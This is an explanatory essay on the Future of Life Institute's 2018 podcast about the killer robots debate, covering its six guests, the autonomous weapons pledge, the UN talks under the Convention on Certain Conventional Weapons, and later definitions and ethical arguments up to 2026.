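# The 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast "Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate"

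## The episode, its six guests and the UN talks of 2018

The Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018) is a podcast episode about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decision once someone has activated them. Campaigners call them killer robots or fully autonomous weapons. Diplomats at the United Nations call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, and disagree about exactly what the term covers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked on large-scale risks from new technology since 2014, released the episode on 31 July 2018, four weeks before governments were due to resume talks on such weapons in Geneva.

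Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) hosts the episode, which runs for about two hours and consists of five interviews with six people, two of whom share an interview. Going by the start times in FLI's show notes, the first guest, Paul Scharre, gets 37 minutes, and Richard Moyes gets ten. Conn recorded the interviews separately, so the guests never argue with each other, although she puts one of Scharre's points to two of the others.

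### The guests

Scharre served in the US Army as a Ranger, with tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, and then worked at the Pentagon, where he helped write the Defense Department's internal guidance on autonomous weapons. By 2018 he directed the technology and national security programme at the Center for a New American Security, a bipartisan think tank in Washington, and had just published *Army of None*, a book about autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at Australia's University of New South Wales, calls himself an accidental activist. Prototype weapons had alarmed him, and he felt that scientists in his field should speak up.

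Moyes was managing director of Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law. He usually gets credit for the phrase "meaningful human control", meaning human involvement informed enough to count as a real decision about the use of force. Mary Wareham and Bonnie Docherty, who share an interview, both worked for Human Rights Watch. Wareham also coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that launched publicly in April 2013. Docherty also taught at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, and did most of the legal research and writing on the issue for Human Rights Watch and the clinic. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York, co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009.

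Four of the six (Moyes, Wareham, Docherty and Asaro) came from organisations that had founded the Campaign. Walsh had helped to organise FLI's own initiative that summer, and Asaro held an FLI grant for work on legal liability. Scharre was the only guest from the defence world, but he had spoken at a Campaign event in Geneva in April.

### The pledge

FLI made the episode to explain a pledge that its president, Max Tegmark, had announced on 18 July 2018 at a large AI conference in Stockholm. Signatories of the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) agree that people should never delegate to a machine the decision to take a human life. Their moral reason is that machines would take lives for which other people, or nobody, would be culpable. Their practical reason is that such weapons would make killing easier, less risky and harder to trace, and that a single group could set off an arms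 race that nobody has the means to manage. They ask governments for international norms, regulations and laws. Until these exist, they promise to take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone who does.

That promise is broad, and "support" could be read to cover a lot, but the text provides for no monitoring or penalties. It also excludes much military technology. Conn (2018) explained in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* that it does not cover the drones then in use, because people control them, or systems that only defend against other weapons, because "lethal" implies killing a human being. A company could therefore sign and keep selling to armed forces. Clearpath Robotics did so, and according to Asaro it was the largest supplier of robots to the Canadian military.

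When the pledge launched, Conn counted over 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals as signatories. By the episode two weeks later, the count had risen to over 220 organisations and over 2,800 individuals. Signatories included Google DeepMind and its founders, Elon Musk, Google's research head Jeff Dean, and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Wareham welcomed the pledge mostly as a message to governments, since only they could make law.

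### The treaty and its rules

The governments held their talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause soldiers needless suffering or hit civilians indiscriminately. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the convention itself contains only general provisions, and the prohibitions are in protocols, one for each kind of weapon. Any member state may propose a new protocol. The five so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by war. States join the protocols separately, so a new one would not automatically bind all members. In July 2023 the CCW had 126 parties, of which 109 had accepted the laser protocol.

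Campaigners liked this treaty because states had agreed under it in 1995 to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before anyone had used them. Docherty and Wareham wanted a similar pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons.

The CCW is part of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The general rules of that law apply to every weapon. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage expected, and take precautions to spare civilians. Massacring a village with a robot was therefore already unlawful without a new treaty. States disagreed about whether the general rules were enough or autonomous weapons needed a rule of their own.

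They could settle this only by consensus. Wareham explains in the episode that the CCW does not vote, and that a proposal moves forward if everyone in the room agrees or at least does not object. One government can therefore stop a negotiation before it begins, and she expected that threat especially from Russia.

The talks started in 2014 as informal meetings. In December 2016, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue them formally, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). Any interested state may attend, and so may UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered campaign groups. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, counted 84 states at the April 2018 session. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists FLI and the organisations of five of the six guests among that year's participants, and Walsh mentions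 in the episode that he was at the April meeting. The Group could discuss options and recommend further work, but it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### Where the talks stood in July 2018

Wareham tells Conn that there had been five meetings since May 2014, each lasting a week at most. Eighty-five countries had spoken on the subject, most of them briefly. Twenty-six supported a ban, and nearly all the countries that had spoken accepted that humans must keep some form of control over the use of force.

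Wareham also says that a majority of countries now want to negotiate new international law, but her own written count in May 2018 listed 32 such states, well short of half of the 85. The figure is higher if group statements are included, because a group of African states and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, had both called for a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol. But the Campaign was still inviting members of those groups to make the call individually, and a government that lets a bloc speak for it may not fight very hard for the position later.

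On the other side, Wareham names Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that called it premature to decide where the talks should lead. Her report names more states. In it, France and the United Kingdom join those three in explicitly rejecting any move to negotiate new law, and the states that did not support such a move also include Australia, Belgium, Germany, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Turkey.

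"Premature" could mean several things. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks closely, reported that at the November 2017 session Israel thought it too early even to attempt a definition, while the UK thought it too early for a ban because there was no definition. Because the talks require consensus, those two positions leave little room for anything but further discussion.

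*The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, sets out four options under discussion in 2018. States could negotiate a legally binding instrument. They could adopt a political declaration, as France and Germany proposed, which would state principles such as the importance of human control without creating legal duties. They could share information on how to apply existing law, for instance in the legal reviews that states carry out on new weapons. Or they could do nothing. Wareham thought a declaration did not go nearly far enough. The Campaign wanted states to agree in November to start negotiating, and in its April statement, which Human Rights Watch (2018) published, it said they could conclude a new protocol by the end of 2019. Wareham similarly tells Conn that the negotiation itself should take a year or two,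 and that the slow part is getting governments to want a treaty.

### China's half-ban

The 26 included China. On 13 April 2018 its delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the Campaign asked for details, the delegation confirmed that it wanted to ban their use but not their development or production. The Campaign listed China with an asterisk, the first state to get one. Walsh, who says the announcement surprised everyone at the meeting, could not tell whether China was sincere or just being disruptive. He also thought a ban on use was too weak, because weapons that exist may be used, by accident or otherwise.

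China had leaned this way before. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, denied that they could judge proportionality, and supported a protocol modelled on the one for blinding lasers. But it also dismissed "meaningful human control" as a vague concept, so China never fully shared the Campaign's position.

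The larger difficulty is China's definition of an autonomous weapon. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, examines the paper China submitted just before the April announcement. Under its definition, the weapon had to be lethal, free of human control during its entire task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in its killing, and able to learn on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. Kania reads this as excluding any weapon that has an off switch or can distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. Probably no army would want the weapons that remain. Kania also reported that, on the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

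Even so, Wareham thought it was significant that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are among the states best placed to build these weapons, no longer agreed. China now said that existing law was insufficient. Russia and the United States said it was too early to decide on an outcome, the UK seemed content with things as they were, and France wanted a declaration without legal force. She is right that they were split, but on whether to negotiate new law, the question that mattered most to the Campaign, China was alone against the other four, and it had defined the weapon so narrowly that supporting new law required it to give up very little.

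### Two questions, and who was missing

In the episode, Scharre complains that people on all sides conflate the question of whether autonomous weapons would make war better or worse with the question of whether countries can be brought to restrain them. In his experience, people believe either that the weapons are horrible and a treaty would get rid of them, or that they would make war clean and humane and bans never work anyway. He asks listeners to picture a two-by-two matrix, because a weapon may be terrible and also very hard to ban. He finds it suspiciously convenient that everyone's hopes and forecasts line up.

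Scharre is skeptical of both the weapons and the ban. He suspects that weapons with no human control over targeting would not, on the whole, make war better, because humans add a lot to decisions about lethal force, though he can see why armed forces would want them in some situations. He also thinks the talks were very unlikely to produce restraint on the course they were taking, because telling the major military powers that their future weapons will break humanitarian law does not persuade them. He would have started with what people and machines are each good at and what role humans should keep, and left until later whether to make the answer legally binding. He still calls himself a huge supporter of the UN process, and blames part of its slowness on deliberate obstinacy by some governments.

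The other five agree with him about the weapons and want new law, but they give very unequal attention to whether states will adopt it. Wareham and Docherty argue at length that a ban is achievable, and Moyes talks about building a partnership of sympathetic states and organisations that could bring about a treaty. Walsh and Asaro mostly explain why states should prohibit the weapons.

No guest in the episode defends autonomous weapons or argues that existing law is enough. Scharre mentions both views, but only as things he has heard and does not fully believe. FLI was campaigning, and chose guests accordingly. Conn tells Scharre that "I personally support banning lethal autonomous weapons", and closes the episode by inviting listeners to sign the pledge and read FLI's replies to the arguments in favour of the weapons.

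Boulanin and colleagues name Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States as governments that in 2018 leaned towards no new measures, on the ground that humanitarian law already applied in full. Fewer states openly advocated autonomous weapons. The Carnegie Council noted that at the 2015 meeting no state had said it was actively pursuing them, and only Israel and the United States had explicitly kept the option of acquiring them. Wareham says in the episode that these two states were still the only ones that wanted to talk about benefits.

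*Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), which the United States submitted for the April session, makes that case most fully. It argues that autonomy can save civilians, and that states should encourage the technology instead of trying to stigmatise or ban it. This position does not fit neatly on Scharre's map, which covers whether restraint is possible, not whether it is desirable. One of the paper's examples is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Precise weapons let forces use fewer bombs and smaller warheads, and so kill fewer bystanders. The argument is serious, but most of the weapons in the paper are either defensive systems or guided munitions that steer themselves to a target a person has already chosen. Only a few, such as a bomb whose submunitions find and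 attack tanks with their own sensors, come close to the kind that worried Conn's guests.

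## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and how much human control is enough

### Function or intelligence

When Conn asks Scharre how he defines an autonomous weapon, Scharre calls it "sort of the million-dollar question". He had watched delegates at the UN argue heatedly while clearly picturing different things. Some imagined a machine with human or superhuman intelligence, like the Terminator, and others something an engineer could build today, such as a robot vacuum cleaner with a gun on it. He thinks both are probably bad ideas, but for very different reasons.

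Under Scharre's own definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can complete an entire engagement by itself: search for targets, identify them, decide whether to attack, and carry out the attack. The definition doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a similar approach, concentrating on the "critical functions" of selecting a target and applying force to it. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), he describes autonomy as the freedom that people give a machine to perform some task, in some environment, for some period of time. Even a thermostat, which isn't intelligent, has a little autonomy because it switches the heating on and off within limits that its owner has set.

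Scharre leaves intelligence out of his definition because he has heard people excuse a crude weapon as merely "automated", although a crude weapon that picks its own targets may be the more pressing danger. Walsh says "stupid AI" is what worries him for the next ten years or so. The definition also affects how urgent the subject looks. Scharre says military people don't see human-level machine intelligence as a near-term problem at all, but many would say that a fairly simple weapon that searches a wide area and attacks what it finds is very doable today.

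The British government defined autonomous weapons by their intelligence, requiring a system that could understand a commander's intent. Moyes considered this close to science fiction. No existing weapon could do it, nor could any likely to exist soon. The definition therefore excluded systems that were already causing legal and practical problems, which left British diplomats with little to contribute on how much human control those systems needed. Moyes said they "a little bit ruled themselves out", though he saw some recent British publications as a sign that the government's position was shifting. China's definition had much the same effect because it excluded any weapon with an off switch.

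Docherty defines an autonomous weapon as a system that can select a target and choose to fire on it without meaningful human control. She does not want more detail yet, because treaty negotiators usually settle the definition last. Wareham adds that the campaign is about weapons that physically kill people, not cyberattacks. Their definition resembles Scharre's, but it also requires a lack of meaningful human control. A weapon that runs through the whole cycle within very tight limits might therefore meet his definition but not theirs. Applying their definition requires first deciding how much control is enough.

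The most common definition, according to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, comes from the Pentagon's 2012 directive. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, proposed a similar definition for lawyers and argued that weapons meeting it already existed. Scharre often hears that argument from people who conclude that the debate is needless, and he disagrees with them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still complained that nobody could agree on what the term means.

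### Torpedoes, a missile and a bus

Scharre's reply to the sceptics starts with the homing torpedo. In the Second World War, German submarines had trouble hitting moving ships, so engineers put microphones in torpedoes, which steered towards the loudest propeller noise. Scharre calls these weapons semi-autonomous because the crew already knew of a target when they fired. Most guided missiles still work this way. He worries about a weapon that someone launches without knowing where the enemy is, and that finds and attacks the enemy without radioing back for approval.

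The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s falls somewhere in between. A patrol aircraft would find a Soviet ship and radio its position to a destroyer beyond the horizon, which would launch the missile. The ship would have moved by the time the missile arrived, so the missile flew a search pattern over the area where the ship might be and attacked a ship when it found one. A person had picked out a particular ship, but the missile was bad at telling ships apart and might have hit a neutral one. Scharre says he calls it autonomous only because of this uncertainty.

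So his definition depends on more than a weapon's functions. The torpedo and the Tomahawk both find the ship with their own sensors, but they differ in how much the crew can know about what the weapon will hit.

The Navy never used the missile and eventually withdrew it. Scharre had no official document explaining why, but based on conversations with people who knew the weapon, he attributes it to distrust of the targeting and the cost of wasting a missile that finds no target. He notes that a drone can fly home if it finds nothing, which removes the concern about waste.

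The Israeli Harpy is a clearer case of an autonomous weapon. It flies over an area, looks for radar signals and attacks the source, and nobody needs to know beforehand where the radar is. Scharre calls it an exception among the weapons in service in 2018. As far as he knew, no one had used it in combat in its fully autonomous mode.

Its successor, the Harop, did see combat. Scharre believes that Azerbaijan used one in Nagorno-Karabakh, the region it disputed with Armenia, to hit what looked like a bus full of fighters. The Harop has a human-in-the-loop mode, in which it cannot attack until a person approves. Because a bus gives off no radar signal, and Scharre knew of no version of the Harop that could recognise a bus by itself, he concludes that a person probably directed the strike. But the manufacturer told him little when he asked, and he could not establish whether the Harop also had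 an autonomous mode. Outsiders may know exactly what a weapon hit but not whether it was acting autonomously, because that depends on software that the maker has good reasons to keep secret.

Scharre also uses the Harpy to point out that listeners often cannot tell whether critics object only to weapons that target people or to weapons that target anything. Targeting people raises different problems from targeting objects. For example, a weapon can identify a radar more reliably than it can identify a fighter who wears no uniform.

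Eight years later, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to write a similar distinction into law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its reason for the second rule is that other objects can change status. A bus that has been carrying soldiers may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. A Harpy attacking military radars would satisfy this rule, but a Harop that attacked buses autonomously would not. The draft going into the Group's final session contained neither rule, although earlier drafts had included the second.

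### One minute or eight hours

At the Pentagon, Scharre had to turn the idea that humans should choose the targets into guidance that weapons developers could use, such as how long a weapon may loiter and how big its sensor's field should be. In an example he gives Conn, someone fires a missile at a tank, and the missile uses its own radar to home in as the tank moves. If the missile can search for only one minute in a one-kilometre area, he says, the human still controls what it hits. If it can search for eight hours over 1,000 kilometres, he says it is a completely different weapon. He compares the first to a police dog that an officer sends after a suspect, and the second to a mad dog roaming the streets.

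Scharre does not say whether his kilometres measure area. If he means square kilometres, the first missile covers 1 square kilometre for 1 minute and the second covers 1,000 square kilometres for 480 minutes. Multiplying area by time gives a figure 480,000 times as large for the second missile, or about nineteen doublings, and none of those doublings looks like the point where the human loses control. (If he means a square with sides of 1,000 kilometres, the ratio is 480 million.) Scharre raises the same question about time alone, asking whether the limit is one minute, two, ten or twenty.

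Regulators could pick a number anyway, as they do for speed limits. But area multiplied by time is only a rough guide to the risk, which also depends on how many things the missile could mistake for its target. Suppose a stretch of ocean holds one merchant ship in every 1,000 square kilometres. The small search has about one chance in a thousand of including a merchant ship, whereas the large search would include one on average at the start, and others might sail in over the eight hours. In a city, a single square kilometre might hold thousands of vehicles. Scharre therefore expects the right limits for tanks in a city to be very different from those for ships on the high seas.

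### Meaningful human control

Moyes starts from the person instead of the machine. He observes that nobody is really proposing weapons without any human control. Conn mentions the "empty hangar problem", which she heard about from the researcher Heather Roff. No commander is going to walk down to the hangar and discover that the planes have gone to war by themselves. Humans will always be involved somewhere, so we don't learn much from their presence.

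Even at the moment of firing, a "human in the loop" may not have meaningful control over the attack. Moyes gives the example of a person who presses a button because a computer screen says so, without understanding the situation. Roff had already criticized the phrase in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016), because "the loop" could mean the few seconds around the trigger or the whole process by which a headquarters chooses targets. She preferred to ask what task people are handing over and how much they know when they do so.

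Moyes thinks control depends on the commander knowing enough about the place where force is likely to be used and what it will do there. Some existing weapons search a small area for the heat shape of an armoured vehicle, then attack the vehicle. He thinks people accept these weapons because the area is limited and the attack comes soon after the commander starts the mission.

Humanitarian law places duties on commanders for each "attack", and one attack may include many individual uses of force. When a weapon searches a larger area for longer, the commander's single assessment has to cover places nobody has looked at and hours still to come. If a week of strikes across a province counted as one attack, for example, a commander could formally meet the legal duty by weighing the likely harm to civilians once, on the first morning, but the duty would then protect hardly anyone. Moyes concludes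 that a weapon may operate independently only for a reasonably constrained period, within which the commander can still understand the context.

This is a good argument because it starts from duties that states already accept, but it does not provide a cut-off either. Humanitarian law sets no maximum size for an attack, so some of the vagueness moves from "control" to "attack". Asaro, who made a very similar case alongside Roff in 2016, acknowledged questions about how far a single decision extends.

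Critics mostly object that the standard is vague. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, calls it "useless, and potentially harmful" unless it is refined, and proposes to test weapons by time, geography and discernment. The United States, in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), defends a different term, "appropriate levels of human judgment", arguing that no fixed level suits every weapon and situation, and that less human involvement is sometimes better. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) are more sympathetic to human control, but also doubt that a single standard can work for everything from a system that shoots down incoming rockets to a weapon that hunts for targets among civilians. They are equally critical of a Dutch approach that would leave a weapon unrestrained once it is deployed.

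Wareham says some states interpret human control so broadly that good programming, sensible design or a legal review of the weapon would satisfy it. All of those happen before anybody knows whom the weapon will attack. She insists on human control over selecting targets and firing on them, and Asaro says that programming a system in advance is not really a human decision.

Moyes was not too concerned about the wording. States talked about necessary control, sufficient control or human judgment, and he saw pros and cons in each. He cared more that they were now discussing the human element at all. That was probably the right attitude in 2018, when he was trying to start a conversation. The wording would matter more in a treaty, because a commander could exercise "appropriate" judgment once, before launch, and have no control over anything that followed.

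### Libya, Ukraine and Gaza

Wars since 2018 have produced cases that are harder to classify. In March 2021 the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces allied to the Tripoli government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against the retreating troops and convoys of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator. Many newspapers announced the first killing by a killer robot, but the panel had not said that the drone killed anyone while operating autonomously, or explained how it chose what to hit. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button. The missing data link does not settle whether the drone was autonomous, since the German torpedoes had none either. If the Kargu-2 did search for its own targets, it was an autonomous weapon by Scharre's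 definition, but the public evidence leaves the same doubt as it did for the Harop strike.

Ukraine's drones are easier to classify. Jamming often cuts the radio link just before a drone reaches its target, so engineers have added software that tracks a target the pilot has marked on the video and completes the attack if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar reported in a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that such autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The pilot has chosen a particular vehicle, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. Such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon in Scharre's sense and fits easily within the limits Moyes accepts.

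With one small further step, however, software that recognises vehicles could search for one if the link fails before the pilot has marked a target. Scharre suggested in the episode that recoverable drones and jammed communications might make armed forces more willing to use such weapons. Geo News's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, states without qualification that countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

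The case from Gaza involves no autonomous weapon. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli outlet, published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants for bombing. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using a system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence.

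If the officers' account is accurate, whoever approved the targets was in almost exactly the position of Moyes's person at the button. But a human approved each target and other humans dropped the bombs, so neither Scharre's definition nor the Pentagon's applies. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, noted that the expert group's draft would not cover such decision-support software either. A system can therefore fail Moyes's test of human control and still fall outside a definition based on the critical functions. Twenty seconds may be plenty of time to decide whether to shoot down a rocket, and Amoroso and Tamburrini accept milder forms of control for some defensive systems, but it is very little time to find out who a person is and who else is in the house.

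### The wording of September 2026

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that operate together. It must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

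This is mostly Scharre's approach. The paragraph does not require a weapon to be intelligent or to understand a commander's intent. In the United Nations session, Nigeria's delegate praised the wording as functional and technologically neutral. The paragraph also leaves out meaningful human control, so states can decide whether a weapon is autonomous before they decide whether its autonomy is acceptable.

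According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the adoption that the Group understood the paragraph to mean that whether a system qualifies depends on what it can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. On that reading, the Harpy seems to qualify because it can kill people standing next to a radar. A Ukrainian drone with a mode for finding its own targets would probably qualify too, even when a pilot picks the target.

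The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group. A weapon still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system if personnel give it only a category of target and it determines which objects in that category to attack, but not if they have themselves identified a particular formation for it to attack. Under this distinction, the Harpy counts and the homing torpedo does not, but the old Tomahawk is hard to classify. Its crew intended to hit one particular Soviet ship, but the missile might have attacked any ship it found in the search area.

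In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international law scholar Aurel Sari points out another difficulty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had used the phrase "functionally integrated combination", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser. In a network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari thinks equipment that is not a weapon might count as part of one, and need a legal review, merely because it could feed into such an attack. Targeting software like Lavender would then fall outside the definition while a person approves each strike, however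 quickly, but might fall inside it once the software could feed an autonomous weapon.

In its 2025 discussions, the Group used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of Moyes's phrase, though Human Rights Watch (2025) treated the two as related concepts. Delegates also had to consider whether control needs to be direct. Paragraph 36 of the draft that went into the final session required human judgement and control, and listed practical measures for achieving them. Other paragraphs prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and called for realistic testing. The ICRC wanted states to keep all these provisions. Wareham had feared that design and testing would replace control over the attack, but the draft required them in addition to that control.

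According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted report still says that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, although Russia and the United States had weakened the text. Governments can interpret that requirement differently. Turkey, where STM makes the Kargu-2, stated in the United Nations session that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control at every phase. It added that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. Moyes could agree with much of this if the parameters were narrow. But Turkey's statement does not distinguish between authorising a search of one square kilometre for a minute and authorising a search of 1,000 square kilometres for eight hours.

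## The arguments against letting machines decide to kill

How long a commander may let a weapon search for targets depends on what goes wrong when nobody is deciding whom it attacks. In the Future of Life Institute episode, Walsh complains that people try to reduce this to one concern at one point in time. He, Docherty and Asaro raise four between them: that machines will make unlawful mistakes, that they kill without reasons, that nobody will answer for what they do, and that they will make the world less stable. Better software would reduce the mistakes, but machines would still kill without reasons, and the instability might get worse.

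### Competence

Walsh says the software that armed forces could field in the next ten years or so won't be able to tell civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack would harm civilians excessively. If he is right, a force that lets such software decide whom to kill will kill people unlawfully.

Telling civilians from combatants is difficult because a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting becomes a lawful target. Sharkey (2018) illustrates this in a summary of Asaro's *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). Under Red Cross guidelines, an act counts as direct participation only if it does enough military harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Someone digging beside a road at night could be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. The two may look the same on camera, but whether the person is a lawful target depends partly on their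 purpose.

Docherty makes a stronger claim than Walsh. She says that weighing military advantage against civilian harm takes legal and ethical judgement, which people base on their understanding of other human beings and of a culture's mores, and that nobody can program that understanding. Walsh expects his claim to stop being true as software improves, but better software could not make Docherty's claim false.

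The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of Georgia Tech, thinks both are comparing machines with the wrong thing. His *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* compares them with real soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear, frustration or revenge. A robot doesn't get angry, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It also doesn't have to force new information to fit existing beliefs, as people can. Arkin thinks this habit contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If robots broke the law less often than soldiers do, he argues, there might be a moral duty to use them.

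Arkin's laboratory built a prototype of the necessary software, which he calls an ethical governor and describes in a paper published by UNODA (2017). Before the weapon may fire, the governor compares the planned attack with prohibitions taken from humanitarian law and the rules of engagement, and blocks it if it would violate any. It also checks that a human commander has given an order that requires the attack. Its obvious weakness is that it relies on the weapon's description of the scene, so it will allow an attack on a farmer whom the sensors have labelled as a fighter.

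Arkin himself lists recognising targets among the "profound technological challenges", says his system ran only in simulation, and expected robots to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily". In 2017 he thought battlefield use was probably a decade or two away. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He would also limit the weapons to high-intensity wars between states and to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding the demilitarised zone in Korea. He and Walsh therefore hardly disagree about the weapons of 2018.

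Asaro answered the argument about saving civilians in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020). He says that when the US military switched to precision bombs, the cost of hitting a target fell about tenfold and target lists grew about tenfold. If greater precision cuts bystander deaths per target from 2 to 0.5, but the number of targets grows from 100 to 1,000, total bystander deaths rise from 200 to 500. This is a fair warning, but it applies to any improvement in weapons, including weapons that people control.

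His other, better reply is that if engineers can build software that recognises civilians, they should put it in a gun that won't fire at a civilian, and leave a person to decide whether to fire at anyone else. That would keep much of what Arkin wants. This arrangement works less well when jamming cuts the weapon off from its operator, or when an attack comes too fast for anyone to approve a response.

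Walsh told Conn that machines as intelligent as people were 50 or 100 years away, a timetable that now looks far too slow. By late 2026 leading researchers were speaking of a few years. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expects such machines within years rather than decades, and his co-founder Shane Legg has long put the chance of a minimal version by 2028 at about 50 percent. If they are even roughly right, the incompetence Walsh feared may not last long, although cheap drones will lag behind the best systems because they have to run their software on small chips.

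The other half of Walsh's argument gets stronger as weapons improve. He expected capable weapons to change the speed, duration and accuracy of war, and he feared that bad actors would remove any ethical safeguards the designers had built in. Arkin's governor is software, so whoever controls the weapon may be able to delete it. Arkin's argument that these weapons could save civilians therefore applies only to forces that want to obey the law.

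### Reasons and dignity

Asaro's argument about reasons would apply even to a weapon that never hit a civilian. He says killing is generally wrong, with exceptions such as self-defence and, in war, collective self-defence. To claim an exception, whoever decides to kill must have reasons that justify it. A machine has no such reasons, he argues, because it only checks whether certain conditions hold and applies a rule. He concludes that killing by an autonomous weapon is always arbitrary, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed the same person. He allows that machines may one day understand what it means to take a life, but says programming rules into them doesn't achieve this.

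He links this to dignity, which he thinks people often mistake for a kind of aura around a person. On his more Kantian view, dignity is a relation in which other people respect your rights and override them only for sound reasons. He adds that everyone loses when a society accepts violations of dignity. Slavery and torture lower the value of human life even for people who are not enslaved or tortured, and he thinks killing by machine would do the same.

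Scharre disagrees with the dignity argument, though he doesn't say so in the episode. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* quotes him calling it "unusual, almost bizarre", because combatants have never owed their enemies a dignified death. The article replies that he misses the point. It argues that moral agents owe each other a kind of respect that a machine cannot give, and that the complaint is about this respect rather than how horribly robots kill.

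In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the philosopher and Swiss diplomat Ariadna Pop asks how autonomous weapons differ in this respect from missiles, drones or air strikes, and finds no satisfactory answer. A shell has no reasons for killing either, but the gunner who fires it does, and by the same logic so does the commander who launches an autonomous weapon.

Asaro could reply that the gunner has chosen a place and a time, whereas an autonomous weapon makes a further choice, between one person and another, for which nobody has a reason. But gunners often shell a position without knowing who is in it. Landmines are a harder case for both sides, because the soldier who buries one may have an excellent reason that day, but that reason doesn't apply to the child who steps on it ten years later. A commander's reasons seem to cover only the deaths the commander could foresee, so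 they apply less as the weapon searches for longer and over a wider area, just as control weakens in Moyes's account. In that case the wrong depends on how much control people keep, and a weapon under close enough control would not violate anyone's dignity.

Zając (2020) argues in *No Right To Mercy* that a process that reliably gives the results humanitarian law requires cannot be arbitrary, because it must be responding to the factors that matter under that law. This answers the charge of arbitrariness if "arbitrary" means haphazard. But Asaro means that the killer had no justifying reasons of its own, which could be true even of a machine that never made a mistake.

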